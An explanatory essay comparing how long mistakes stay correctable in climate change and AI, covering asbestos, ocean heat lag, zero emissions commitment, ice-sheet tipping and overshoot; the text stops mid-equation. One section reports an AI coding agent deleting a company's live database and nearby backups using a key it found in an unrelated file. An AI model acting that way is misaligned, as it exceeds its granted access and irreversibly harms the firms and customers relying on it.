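# Delays and irreversibility in climate change and AI: how long mistakes can still be corrected

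## The delays between a mistake and its correction

Greenhouse gas emissions and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could both cause harm that nobody can undo. In both cases, actions take time to have effects, and people take more time to notice those effects and respond. A long delay between cause and harm might give people more time to correct a mistake, or it might give them less, because they may see no reason to act for years.

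A lag is the time between a cause and a particular effect, so the term is unclear unless both are specified. Carbon dioxide warms the air within years and raises the sea over centuries, so "the lag of climate change" could refer to either delay. The cause and effect also need to be specified for AI, where a fault may do nothing for months and then cause damage in seconds.

### One timeline

Six moments matter: the act, the first harm, detection, the decision to respond, the correction taking effect, and the point of no return. Detection is when someone able to act learns of the mistake. After the point of no return, no available action can restore the earlier state on a timescale that matters to the people affected. Detection, decision and correction always come in that order, but the first harm and the point of no return can fall almost anywhere among them, and the first harm can even come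 after the point of no return.

Three spans of time connect these moments. Detection time runs from the mistake until someone able to act knows of it. Response time runs from detection until the correction takes effect, and it includes the time people spend deciding. The correction window runs from the mistake to the point of no return. People can correct a mistake only if

detection time + response time < correction window.

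This way of accounting for delays was made for this comparison and is not a finding of climate science or AI research. It is close to a tautology, but it shows which delays matter.

Suppose an office worker deletes a folder of old contracts by mistake, and the firm overwrites its backups after 30 days. The correction window is then 30 days. If the firm's technician learns of the deletion after 10 days and needs another 10 to find and restore the right backup, the folder is back on day 20. If the technician learns of it after 40 days, the backup is gone, and responding quickly would not help.

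Nothing in that sum mentions when the deletion first hurt anyone. The harm starts when somebody needs a contract and cannot find it. That date matters to the sum only if it is how the technician finds out. A log of deletions would reveal the cause directly; without a log, the technician has to wait for a complaint. Suppose that complaints take 8 days to reach the technician and that a restoration still takes 10:

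| First harm | What reveals the mistake | Detection | Correction takes effect | Result with a 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | A complaint | Day 10 | Day 20 | In time, after 18 days of harm |
| Day 25 | A complaint | Day 33 | Day 43 | Too late |
| Day 25 | The log of deletions | Day 10 | Day 20 | In time, before any harm |

A long lag therefore helps when people can measure the cause before the harm appears, because they may finish the correction before anyone suffers. When harm is the only signal, the same lag leaves less time to correct the mistake. The table is simplified in that it keeps the window at 30 days whatever the lag. In practice, a slow process sometimes delays both the harm and the point of no return, and a long lag is then less of a disadvantage than in the table.

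Safety engineers already work with a sum of this kind. ISO 26262, an international safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, defines a "fault tolerant time interval" as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) explains that safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react within that interval. Texas Instruments (2024), in a manual for its microcontrollers, likens the interval to the "process safety time" of IEC 61508, a broader standard for safety electronics. This deadline is stricter than a point of no return because it is the hazardous event itself, so safety mechanisms can never use harm as the sign of a fault.

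Jones and colleagues also note that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs but have relied on subjective judgement to say when the hazard begins. The paper proposes a hazard score from 0 to 100, which a computer calculates from distance, relative speed, traffic and road conditions. The end of the interval between fault and hazard is hard to determine even for a car with a known fault, and the end of a correction window for the climate or for AI will be much harder to determine.

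Response time may itself depend on detection time, which further complicates the sum. David Collingridge made this problem well known in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that avoiding a technology's harms requires both knowing that they exist or will come and being able to change the technology, and that these rarely coincide. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells his example of the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could foresee its effect on the air. By the time the effect was obvious, change had become slow and expensive because so many other things depended on cars. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, puts more weight on the people who have acquired an interest in keeping a technology going.

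Late detection means the work of correcting a mistake starts later, and it can also make that work take longer. If the technician's work takes 10 days when it starts on day 10, but 25 days when it starts on day 20, then detecting the mistake 10 days later delays its correction by 25 days, from day 20 to day 45.

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover and undo quickly and cheaply. Croy objects that this safety costs money and that nobody can say how much to spend on it. In 1908, for example, no one could have put a price on monitoring the air for exhaust fumes. Croy adds that the mistakes may be rare or trivial, and that a less flexible route may be the reasonable one when a problem is pressing, as in the search for a cure for AIDS. Croy asks only that the options under development include some that are easily corrected.

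The objection seems right as far as it goes, and it also applies to the condition above, which does not specify how long the window is. People have to predict that, at least roughly. Whether to wait for a better prediction is a separate question.

### Slow onset, long persistence, late detection, slow correction

People often call a problem "slow" without saying which part of it is slow. The first harm may come long after the act that causes it, the harm may last a long time, people may detect the problem late, or they may correct it long after everyone knows about it. Any of these can occur without the others, and they call for different remedies. For example, better monitoring doesn't help when a government already has the evidence and does not act on it.

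Asbestos is the usual example of a late harm. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, appears on average about 40 years after a person first breathes in asbestos fibres, according to Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, a history written for the European Environment Agency. A few months of exposure seem to be enough to cause the disease. Until it appears, the harm is dormant, meaning that its cause is in place but it has not yet begun. Nobody can remove the fibres, so the point of no return comes long before the first symptom.

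For the same reason, deaths from asbestos continue after its use ends. The Health and Safety Executive's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026) records 2,146 mesothelioma deaths in 2024. Most deaths from the disease now result from industrial use of asbestos between 1950 and 1980.

The lung disease caused by asbestos was detected about two decades after mining began, but the response took most of a century. Asbestos mining began in Canada in 1879, and in 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the dust was injuring workers. Her report concerned lung damage, which appears sooner than mesothelioma. Gee and Greenberg write that policy-makers received such reports and ignored them. By 1918, American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. Britain introduced dust rules in 1931, after a government study found the lung disease asbestosis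 in 66% of those employed for 20 years or more, but it brought only two prosecutions under the rules before 1969.

The cancers did go unnoticed for longer. Until researchers linked them to asbestos, they were an unnoticed harm, one already happening that nobody able to act had recognised. Researchers linked mesothelioma to asbestos around 1960, and by 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos was the cause. Britain adopted a full ban in 1998, after another 34 years of response time.

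The late onset of disease still slowed the response, through a mechanism that Gee and Greenberg call the "latency lacuna". Factories kept reducing their dust levels, so evidence of disease in any given year reflected the dustier conditions of decades before, and a manufacturer could always reply that present conditions were safe. Nobody could test that claim for another 20 to 40 years, by which time conditions had changed again. Inspectors could measure the dust, but this helped little while they did not know how much was dangerous. To detect a mistake from its cause, people must be able to measure the cause and know reliably what it leads to.

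Asbestos also differs from the deleted folder because people kept using it. Each year of use exposed new people, and each person had their own period in which the harm could still be prevented, so a ban that came too late for one group could still protect the next. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. A Dutch estimate put the number of victims between 1969 and 2030 at 52,600, and found that a ban in 1965 would have spared about 34,000 people.

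Deleting data, by contrast, can do harm at once. On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent (a program that uses an AI model to take actions such as running commands) deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups stored close to the database, according to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*. Rental firms lost bookings, and some could not find the records of customers who had come to collect a car. PocketOS at first believed the data could not be recovered, but its cloud provider, Railway, which also keeps disaster backups, restored it. The mistake could still be corrected, but only after the rental firms had spent hours without their records.

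Railway afterwards extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours, Tom's Hardware reports in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. The delay is deliberate, so that anyone who notices a deletion command within those two days can still reverse it before the loss becomes permanent.

In the autumn of 2026, weeks before the premiere, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge* and had no working backup. Tom's Hardware cites a Swedish newspaper whose sources blamed an AI agent (*Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*), but TV4 denies this and blames human error (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). Whatever the cause, the raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again, but not in time for the planned premiere, and the new date is 2027 (Prada,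 2026, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*). The window for correcting the mistake before the original date was therefore zero, and faster detection would not have helped.

### Greenhouse gases and ocean heat

Carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases let most sunlight through to the ground and absorb much of the heat the ground gives off. Adding carbon dioxide to the air therefore changes the Earth's energy balance, a change called radiative forcing and measured in watts per square metre. In 1979 nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney reviewed the subject for the US government in *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*. They estimated the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide at about 4 watts per square metre. They expected this to eventually warm the surface by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C, partly because warmer air holds more water vapour, which also absorbs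 heat. The eventual warming from a doubling is called the climate sensitivity.

The ocean delays warming because it takes a long time to warm through. Its top few metres alone hold as much heat as the whole atmosphere, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). This gives the climate inertia, a tendency to respond slowly to a push and to keep changing after the push stops. Charney and colleagues thought the ocean might delay the full warming by several decades. They concluded that people might see no clear warming until enough carbon dioxide had built up to make an appreciable change of climate inevitable.

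That is the second row of the table, which treats harm as the only signal. The 1979 review is evidence that there were other signals. Instruments had recorded carbon dioxide rising from about 314 parts per million in 1958 to about 334 in 1979, and scientists could use physics to estimate the forcing from those readings and a range of warming from the forcing. Inspectors of asbestos factories never had as good a way to link their measurements to later harm.

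The review's "several decades" is the time the climate takes to come into balance with a concentration that has risen and stays high. A single emission produces most of its warming sooner, within about a decade. The figure also doesn't measure how long the warming lasts. The review projected that carbon dioxide levels would take centuries to decline because the deep sea turns over so slowly, and some parts of the climate may also have thresholds beyond which they do not return to their earlier state.

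### Training, internal use and release of an AI model

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots and coding agents is a very large set of numbers, called weights. In training, a computer adjusts these numbers over weeks or months until the model's output scores well when it is compared with examples or graded. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, and developers learn what a model does largely by trying it out. The developer's own staff then test the model and use it for their programming and research, before the developer releases it to outsiders. After release, a developer can still withdraw or replace a model that runs only on its own computers, but it cannot recall the copies if it has published the weights for download.

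A mistake can enter at any of these stages. A fault from training does no harm until someone uses the model in a situation that brings it out, which may be on the first day of internal use or long after release. The developer can read every weight in the model, but nobody can dependably forecast from the weights what the model will do. In this respect AI looks more like asbestos dust than like carbon dioxide, since scientists can convert a carbon dioxide reading into an expected warming.

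With AI harms, it is also easy to start measuring the delay too late. At PocketOS, the loss came nine seconds after the agent's command, too soon for anyone to step in. But the agent could delete the data only because it had found a digital key in an unrelated file and Railway's system did not ask for confirmation. Both weaknesses existed before the agent started work. People therefore had more than nine seconds to correct the mistake of leaving the key in that file, and a routine search for stray keys might have found it before it did any harm.

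## How soon warming follows an emission

The delay caused by the ocean's inertia depends on how carbon dioxide changes over time. Warming from a lasting rise in carbon dioxide takes much longer to arrive than warming from a single emission. In most models, if emissions stop, the temperature hardly changes over the following decades. A model with only two layers is enough to explain most of this.

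### The upper ocean and the deep ocean

Geoffroy, Saint-Martin and colleagues (2012), in *Transient climate response in a two-box energy-balance model. Part I*, divide the climate into an upper layer (the atmosphere, the land surface and the top of the ocean) and a lower layer (the deep ocean). T is the warming of the upper layer since before the disturbance, and T₀ is the warming of the lower one. Two equations describe them:

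C × dT/dt = F − λT − γ(T − T₀)

C₀ × dT₀/dt = γ(T − T₀)

The left side of each equation is the rate at which a layer gains heat, which is its heat capacity (C or C₀) times its rate of warming. F is the radiative forcing. For each degree the upper layer warms, it loses another λ watts per square metre to space. It also passes heat down to the deep ocean at a rate set by γ and by how much warmer it is than the water below.

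Suppose carbon dioxide doubles overnight and stays at that level. At first the whole forcing heats the upper layer, which warms within a few years because its heat capacity is small (equal to that of about 80 metres of ocean water in the model average). As this layer warms, it loses more heat to space and to the deep ocean, and the fast warming ends once these two losses together match the forcing. The surface is still below its final temperature because the deep ocean keeps absorbing heat from it. Over the following centuries, the deep ocean warms and absorbs less, and the surface slowly warms the rest of the way.

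Geoffroy and colleagues illustrate this with round numbers: F = 3.9, λ = 1.3, γ = 0.7, C = 8 and C₀ = 100, with heat measured in watts per square metre and time in years. The final warming is F/λ = 3.9/1.3 = 3.0°C. While the deep ocean is still cold, the surface heads for only F/(λ + γ) = 3.9/2.0 = 1.95°C, and the time scale of that approach is C/(λ + γ) = 8/2.0 = 4 years. The deep ocean's time scale is roughly C₀(λ + γ)/(λγ) = 200/0.91 = 220 years. (A time scale here is the time in which about 63% of a response takes place.) The exact solution is very close to these estimates:

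T(t) = 3.0 × [1 − 0.64 e^(−t/4.0) − 0.36 e^(−t/222)]

| Years after the doubling | Surface warming | Share of final warming | Deep-ocean warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4°C | 14% | 0.0°C |
| 10 | 1.8°C | 60% | 0.1°C |
| 100 | 2.3°C | 77% | 1.1°C |
| 500 | 2.9°C | 96% | 2.7°C |

In year 10, about 2.3 of the 3.9 watts escape to space, 1.2 pass into the deep ocean, and the rest is still warming the upper layer.

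To find realistic values, Geoffroy and colleagues fitted the equations to 12 full climate models' simulations of a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. The fast time scale averaged 4.3 years and ranged only from 3.5 to 5.5. The slow one averaged 257 years and ranged from 126 to 698. Most of the simulations covered about 150 years, so the slow time scale is largely an extrapolation. The fitted equations still reproduced a different experiment well, in which carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year.

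Caldeira and Myhrvold (2013), in *Projections of the pace of warming following an abrupt increase*, examined the same quadrupling in 20 models. The median model had completed 54% of its eventual warming after ten years (range 38% to 61%) and 71% after a hundred years (60% to 86%). They estimated that about a quarter of the warming arrives more than a century after the rise. Four of the 20 models warmed by 4°C within the first decade, while three took more than a century to warm that much.

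They also warn against taking the two layers too literally. Curves with three time scales best fitted the warming after the quadrupling, and the shortest time scale was typically under a year, perhaps because land heats so quickly. A model in which heat diffuses down through an ocean without separate layers predicted the warming under the gradual 1% rise about as well as the two-layer model did. The division into "fast" and "slow" is therefore a convenience, but every version that fits shows rapid early warming followed by slow warming that continues for a long time.

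### A single emission

An emission of carbon dioxide raises the gas's concentration in the atmosphere at once. Plants, soils and the ocean then gradually absorb part of the added gas, so the forcing shrinks while the ocean is still warming up. The temperature peaks when the cooling effect of the shrinking forcing balances the warming effect of the ocean's slowing heat uptake.

In *Maximum warming occurs about one decade after a carbon dioxide emission*, Ricke and Caldeira (2014) estimated how long warming takes to peak after an emission. Carbon-cycle models had already simulated a sudden release of 100 billion tonnes of carbon, about nine years of present emissions, but in the more complex models natural variation in temperature obscured the resulting warming. Ricke and Caldeira therefore used those simulations only for the change in carbon dioxide, and took the temperature response from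 the experiments that quadrupled carbon dioxide, where the warming signal is very large.

To combine them, they treated the changing concentration as a series of small steps, worked out the warming that follows each step, and added up the results. They ran all 6,000 combinations of 15 versions of the carbon cycle, 20 values for how much the climate eventually warms, and 20 descriptions of how slowly the ocean responds.

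The median time from emission to peak warming was 10.1 years, and 90% of the combinations fell between 6.6 and 30.7 years. The curve fitted to the median result already reaches 38% of its peak after one year and 93% after five. A century after the emission, 82% of the peak warming remained (90% range 65% to 97%). Pieter Tans, a US government scientist who studies carbon dioxide, told Climate Central (2014) that the response was hardly a peak and was "more like a step."

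The range measures only how far models disagree, and all of them may share an error. The method also treats carbon uptake and heat uptake as independent, although an ocean that absorbs carbon quickly probably absorbs heat quickly too. Neither weakness seems large enough to turn one decade into the 40 or 50 years that people often quote. Ricke and Caldeira list examples of that belief, including a statement by one of the two that the climate takes several decades to respond fully to emission cuts, and a remark by Steven Chu, a former US energy secretary, that damage done today would not be visible for at least 50 years. They accept that Chu may be right about damage, since sea level and ice keep responding long after the air has warmed.

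Warming can follow an emission quickly and still be too small to detect. Ricke and Caldeira's median estimate is 0.0022°C of warming per billion tonnes of carbon. The world emits about 11 billion tonnes a year, so one year's emissions warm the planet by about 0.02°C, which is less than the natural variation from one year to the next. If the whole world stopped emitting for a year, the benefit would arrive within a decade, but nobody could pick it out of the temperature record. People would have to infer it from carbon dioxide measurements and physics, as Charney and colleagues did with the warming itself.

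### Larger emissions

Zickfeld and Herrington (2015), in *The time lag between a carbon dioxide emission and maximum warming*, replied that the lag also depends on the size of the emission. They used a single climate model and released different amounts of carbon into a pre-industrial atmosphere:

| Carbon released at once | Time to peak warming |
|---|---|
| 100 billion tonnes | 11 years (counting only the first century) |
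| 1,000 billion tonnes | 31 years |
| 5,000 billion tonnes | 785 years |

Warming peaks later after a large release of carbon dioxide than after a small one, because the concentration declines more slowly from its peak. The forcing declines more slowly still, since it depends on the logarithm of the concentration, and removing a given amount of carbon dioxide makes less difference when the air already contains a lot. The ocean's uptake of heat also takes longer to fall, which delays peak warming further.

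The time of the peak is a fragile measure, so these numbers challenge the ten-year figure less than they seem to. When a temperature curve is almost flat, a slight tilt can move its highest point by decades or centuries while barely changing the temperature. In the 1,000-billion-tonne case, 93% of the peak warming had arrived within ten years, and the extra two decades brought only the last 7%. The largest release equals about 450 years of present emissions at once. Zickfeld and Herrington conclude that most of the warming comes early and that the people who cut emissions will benefit from the cuts.

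They also infer that each new emission will take longer to reach its full effect as carbon dioxide accumulates. That seems likely but rests on one model. Ricke and Caldeira point out that at a higher concentration the ocean absorbs new carbon more slowly, but each tonne left in the air adds less forcing, so the amount of warming from an emission stays roughly the same.

### Warming in the pipeline

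The phrase "warming in the pipeline", often used for future warming that past emissions have already made certain, can refer to two very different amounts. The warming still to come if the concentration of carbon dioxide stays constant is large. In the worked example, 0.7°C is still to come a century after the doubling. The warming still to come if emissions stop is called the zero emissions commitment, and most estimates put it near zero.

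The difference arises because land and ocean keep absorbing carbon dioxide after emissions stop, so the concentration falls. To hold it constant, people would have to keep emitting just enough to replace what land and ocean take up. Past emissions alone therefore do not commit the world to the larger amount of warming in the pipeline, which depends partly on future emissions.

The two-layer model shows how the balance works. Once the upper layer has settled, the surface temperature is approximately

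T = (F + γT₀)/(λ + γ)

If the deep ocean warms by another 0.3°C, the surface warms too, unless F falls by γ × 0.3 = 0.21 watts per square metre. A fall of about 4% in the carbon dioxide concentration, for example from 500 to 481 parts per million, is enough to do this.

The equations don't require the two changes to match, so finding out whether they do takes full models of climate and carbon. *flat10MIP* (Sanderson, Brovkin and colleagues, 2025) tests this by adding 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year, close to the present rate, to each model for 100 years and then stopping emissions abruptly. Warming had reached 1.1 to 2.4°C across the models by that point, and temperatures then stayed roughly level even though carbon dioxide declined.

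Sanderson, Sandstad and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition of the Zero Emissions Commitment*, then separated the two effects in ten of these models. Fifty years after emissions stop, the ocean's delayed response has added 0.216°C of warming on average, and the loss of carbon from the air has removed 0.231°C. The paper describes this near match as a physical coincidence, because the two processes happen to run at similar speeds. The effects do not cancel exactly in any one model, with eight cooling slightly and two warming. The spread among models is more than twice as large for the heat effect as for the carbon effect.

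Other recent estimates also lean towards slight cooling:

- Williams, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A normalised framework for the Zero Emissions Commitment*, report a mean of −0.11°C after 50 years in nine models, with a range from −0.3 to 0.28°C.
- Borowiak, King and colleagues (2025), in *Revised estimates of temperature changes under net zero CO2 emissions*, filtered out natural variability on several time scales and found a median of −0.19°C, with a range from −0.44 to 0.04°C.

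Part of the spread comes from the design of the experiments. In an older set-up, which Williams and colleagues use, carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year, so emissions are well above today's rate when they stop. In flat10MIP, where emissions are steady, the commitment is about 30% smaller on average, whether positive or negative, probably because the climate stays closer to balance. Natural variability also matters when the commitment is only a tenth or two of a degree, and most of the full models in flat10MIP have only one run of each experiment, so the variability can't be averaged out.

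The near-balance may not hold at higher levels of warming. In *State Dependence of Zero Emissions Commitment (ZEC) in Multi-Model TIPMIP Simulations* (2026), Gibbs, Jones and colleagues compared model simulations in which emissions stop at different levels of warming, as part of an international project on tipping points. In the preliminary results, the zero emissions commitment stays near zero up to about 2°C of warming. Above that, the models diverge, and most continue to warm after emissions stop.

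Up to about 2°C, stopping emissions more or less stops the warming, so the physical part of the delay in correcting a mistake is short. If the preliminary results hold, stopping later will achieve less, because some warming will continue after emissions end.

### Taking the carbon out again

Once emissions reach zero, the temperature stays near its new level for decades at least, and the earlier climate does not return on its own. flat10MIP includes an experiment that tests whether removing the carbon would restore the earlier climate.

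In this version emissions decline steadily from year 100, reach zero in year 150 and then turn negative, meaning people remove more carbon dioxide than they emit. From year 200 they remove a net 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year, and by year 300 they have removed as much as they had emitted. Global temperature is then between 0.7°C below and 0.5°C above its starting point, depending on the model. In most models temperature peaks slightly before emissions reach zero.

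Some models end up colder than they began. By year 300 the ocean still holds 120 to 220 billion tonnes more carbon than at the start, and since total carbon has returned to its original amount, the air must hold less than it did. In the models that stay warmer, heat left in the deep ocean is a likely cause, though Sanderson and colleagues find that no existing framework accounts for all the differences.

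The comparison also included three much simpler climate models, which researchers use to explore thousands of cases with little computing power. Two of them showed more cooling during the removal than any of the full models did. Plans based on such simple models may therefore overestimate how well removal works.

For global temperature alone, these models show no obvious point beyond which reversal becomes impossible. But the reversal takes two centuries from when emissions begin to fall, and it requires an industry that removes carbon about as fast as the world now emits it. Most people alive when the warming peaks would not live to see a recovery in year 300.

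### Hansen's larger pipeline

The climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues argued in 2023 that far more warming remains in the pipeline than most estimates allow. Their case starts from the Earth's energy imbalance. The planet takes in more heat than it gives off, so it must keep warming even if greenhouse gas concentrations stay at present levels. They used a two-layer model with an added factor that makes each watt entering the deep ocean hold back surface warming by more than one watt's worth.

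The reason for the factor is that the ocean warms unevenly. Sanderson and colleagues (2026) review evidence that the pattern of sea-surface temperatures in recent decades has temporarily limited warming. If so, estimates of eventual warming based on those decades will be too low. This supports part of Hansen's argument, but how high climate sensitivity might be is still disputed.

But a larger pipeline at constant concentration adds little to the zero emissions commitment. Sanderson and colleagues calculated that if the share of eventual warming that has already appeared were 10% lower, the pipeline would grow by about 0.5°C, while the temperature 50 years after emissions stop would be only about 0.05°C higher.

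Most of the difference probably has two causes. The deep ocean responds slowly, and in the worked example only about a fifth of its remaining response happens within 50 years. The decline in carbon dioxide also lowers the temperature towards which the surface is heading, so part of the warming in the pipeline never happens.

That seems a good answer to anyone who concludes from Hansen's work that cutting emissions can no longer slow warming in the coming decades. It is a weaker answer for later centuries, when more of the deep ocean's response would have had time to appear, and Sanderson and colleagues caution that their model may not hold on that timescale. It also doesn't apply to a government that intends to stabilise concentrations rather than end emissions, because all the warming in the pipeline still occurs in that case.

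### Aerosols and methane

The zero emissions commitment counts only carbon dioxide. Other emissions stay in the air for much less time, and their effects on temperature appear and fade much faster.

Methane is a strong greenhouse gas, but chemical reactions in the air destroy it, and about 63% of an extra amount is gone after 12 years. With the round numbers of the two-layer model, the warming from a single release of methane peaks after about seven years, almost the same lag as for carbon dioxide. About 8% of that peak is left after 50 years and 4% after a century, compared with 82% for carbon dioxide. These figures leave out the small amount of carbon dioxide that methane turns into. Most of the warming from a mistake with methane therefore goes away within a lifetime once the emissions stop.

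Aerosols are fine particles, many of which cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Sulphate aerosols, which form when people burn coal and oil that contain sulphur, stay in the lower atmosphere for only about a week before rain washes them out. If they are offsetting 1 watt per square metre of forcing and the sulphur emissions stop, their cooling effect disappears within weeks. The two-layer model then warms by about 0.1°C in the first year and nearly 0.5°C in the first ten, even though the ocean's inertia is the same as before.

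Aerosols make it harder to judge a correction by its results. A coal-fired power station without filters emits carbon dioxide and sulphur. When it closes, the cooling from its sulphate aerosols ends within weeks, while most of the warming from the carbon dioxide it has already emitted continues for more than a century. The closure prevents a great deal of later warming, but global temperature may rise slightly at first.

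## Slow climate changes and how long a threshold can be exceeded

If emissions stop before warming passes about 2°C, air temperature stays roughly level in most models. But the sea keeps rising and the ice sheets keep shrinking for centuries. Some of the ice may pass the point of no return while nearly all of the resulting sea-level rise is still to come.

### Why the sea keeps rising

Sea water expands as it warms, so sea level depends on how much heat the whole ocean has absorbed. In the two-layer example of a sudden doubling of carbon dioxide, the surface completes 60% of its warming within ten years, but by then the two layers have absorbed only 7% of the heat they will eventually absorb. That share reaches 38% after a century and 90% after 500 years. The example holds the concentration constant. If emissions stop instead, the deep ocean absorbs less heat in total, but it keeps warming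 long after the surface has stopped.

Ice sheets adjust even more slowly. They gain ice from snowfall and lose it through melting and through glaciers that flow into the sea. Warming upsets this balance quickly, but a sheet kilometres thick needs centuries or millennia to reach a new one. Greenland holds enough ice to raise the sea by 7.4 metres, West Antarctica by 5.3 metres and East Antarctica by 52 metres (Stokes, Bamber and colleagues, 2025, *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets*). About 230 million people live within one metre of sea level.

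In *Multi-century global and regional sea-level rise commitments from cumulative greenhouse gas emissions*, Nauels, Nicholls and colleagues (2025) estimated how much sea-level rise is already unavoidable. They used a simple climate model in which all greenhouse gas emissions drop to zero in a chosen year. The table gives their median sea level in 2300, in metres above the 1995–2014 average.

| Emissions stop after | Emissions until then close to current policies | Emissions until then fall very steeply |
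|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 2030 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 2050 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 2090 | 1.08 | 0.44 |

The likely range of sea-level rise from emissions up to 2020 is 0.20 to 0.41 metres. For emissions under current policies up to 2090, it is 0.69 to 1.77 metres, and the sea would still be rising in 2300. Ice is the weakest part of the estimate, because a simple model can only reproduce the ice behaviour of the detailed models it was fitted to.

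An older estimate of the effect of delay is larger. *Committed sea-level rise under the Paris Agreement and the legacy of delayed mitigation action* (2018) found that each five years' delay in the peak of carbon dioxide emissions adds about 0.2 metres to the median rise by 2300. In the table, it takes 20 years of emissions at current-policy levels, from 2030 to 2050, to add about the same amount (0.21 metres). The difference is probably partly because a later peak also means higher emissions in the decades after it, which Nauels and colleagues deliberately excluded.

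Little of this difference will be visible this century. *Mapping tipping risks from Antarctic ice basins under global warming* (Winkelmann, Garbe and colleagues, 2026) cites projections from several models that put Antarctica's median contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 at 11 or 12 centimetres, whichever emissions path the world follows. The projections diverge sharply after 2100. *Today's Emissions Choices Cause Stark Differences in Future Sea-Level Rise from Antarctica* (2025), a summary of new research by the International Cryosphere Climate Initiative, gives a contribution of up to 6 metres by 2300 under very high emissions. A government in 2090 could therefore tell almost nothing about whether its climate policy had worked from Antarctica's effect on sea level.

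### Ice loss that sustains itself

Some ice loss causes further ice loss. As the surface of an ice sheet melts, it sinks to a lower altitude, where warmer air melts it faster. A second process threatens ice that rests on ground below sea level, including much of the ice in West Antarctica. If the ground slopes downwards inland, a retreating ice front moves into deeper water, where the ice is thicker and flows into the sea faster, so the front retreats further. Stokes and colleagues also discuss a third process, in which tall ice cliffs collapse one after another, but researchers dispute whether it happens on a large scale, and there is no sign of it today.

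Ice sheets take centuries to millennia to retreat and tens of thousands of years to regrow. The ice can physically come back, but too slowly to help anyone living on a coast.

Winkelmann and colleagues studied how much warming it would take for each part of the Antarctic ice sheet to start losing its ice. They divided the ice sheet into 18 drainage basins, warmed a detailed ice model very slowly, and held the temperature at each full degree until the ice stopped changing. Some basins shrank gradually, while others changed little over several degrees and then lost most of their ice within one more degree of warming.

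The basin of the Thwaites and Pine Island glaciers in West Antarctica was among the most sensitive. In the model, it eventually loses about 70% of its ice at only 1°C of warming, which raises the sea by 0.9 metres. The world has already warmed by about 1.3°C, so if the model is right, warming has already passed the threshold for this rise, nearly all of which has yet to happen. At 1 to 2°C, West Antarctica as a whole would lose enough ice to raise the sea by about 2.1 metres. It would probably not regrow to its modern size unless the world became at least 1°C colder than before industrialisation.

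This result comes from one model and describes the final state if the temperature never falls again. It doesn't show whether the loss is already inevitable, because that depends on how long the warmth lasts.

Stokes and colleagues argue more broadly that today's warming, if it persisted, would probably bring several metres of sea-level rise over the coming centuries. Part of their evidence is the last warm period between ice ages, about 125,000 years ago, when the world was 0.5 to 1.5°C warmer than in pre-industrial times and the sea probably stood several metres higher than now. Published estimates of that peak range from 1 to 9 metres, so it is only a rough guide. Their projection is much higher than the 0.29 metres in the table partly because Nauels and colleagues end all emissions and stop counting in 2300, while Stokes and colleagues assume that the warming persists. Some disagreement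 about ice also remains.

Detection is a problem here too. Stokes and colleagues warn that people may not know they have set off an unstable retreat until it is well under way. Even warming past 1.5°C takes years to confirm. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, counts 1.5°C as exceeded when a 20-year average is above it and dates the crossing to the middle of those 20 years, so anyone who waits for that average learns of the crossing ten years late.

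### What a tipping threshold is

A state is stable if the system returns to it after a small push. A tipping threshold is the level of a driver, such as temperature, beyond which the current stable state no longer exists.

A ball sits in a shallow dent on a hillside. If someone slowly tilts the hillside, the downhill rim gets lower until, at a certain angle, the dent disappears. That angle is the threshold. The ball then starts to roll, but slowly, because the ground where the dent was is still almost level. If the person tilts the hillside back soon enough, the dent forms again with the ball inside it, but if the ball has already rolled past the place where the rim reappears, it keeps going.

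The threshold is a level of the driver, and the point of no return is a moment some time after the driver crosses that level. In an overshoot, the driver exceeds the threshold only temporarily. An overshoot is safe if the system ends up in its original state.

Mathematicians call this kind of threshold a fold. Below it, the system can rest in two states, a stable one (the bottom of the dent) and an unstable one (the top of the rim). As the driver rises, the two states move closer together until they meet at the threshold and disappear.

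### The overshoot law

How long can an overshoot last? Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, derived a simple answer for folds. The system avoids tipping if

d × R × t² ≤ 16, approximately.

R is the largest amount by which the driver exceeds the threshold, and t is the time the driver spends above it. d describes the system and equals λ²/D, measured close to the threshold, where D is how far the driver is still below the threshold and λ is the rate at which the system recovers from small pushes.

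The condition is easier to read when rearranged for time:

t ≤ 4 × (1/λ) × √(D/R)

Here 1/λ is the system's recovery time. If the exceedance R equals the distance D at which the recovery time was measured, the driver can stay above the threshold for about four recovery times. That is 400 years for a system that recovers in a century and four years for one that recovers in a year. An exceedance four times as large halves the time the driver can stay above the threshold.

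A faster system allows a shorter overshoot because the processes that return it to its stable state also carry it away once that state has gone. If the ball on the hillside sits in thick syrup, it creeps back to the bottom of the dent after a push, and creeps just as slowly downhill after the dent disappears. Without the syrup, it moves quickly in both cases.

The number 16 comes from a short calculation. Let s be the time since the driver peaked, and let the exceedance follow a parabola, R − cs². Let x be how far the system is from the state in which the stable and unstable states merge. Near the threshold, x changes according to

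dx/ds = a(R − cs² + κx²)

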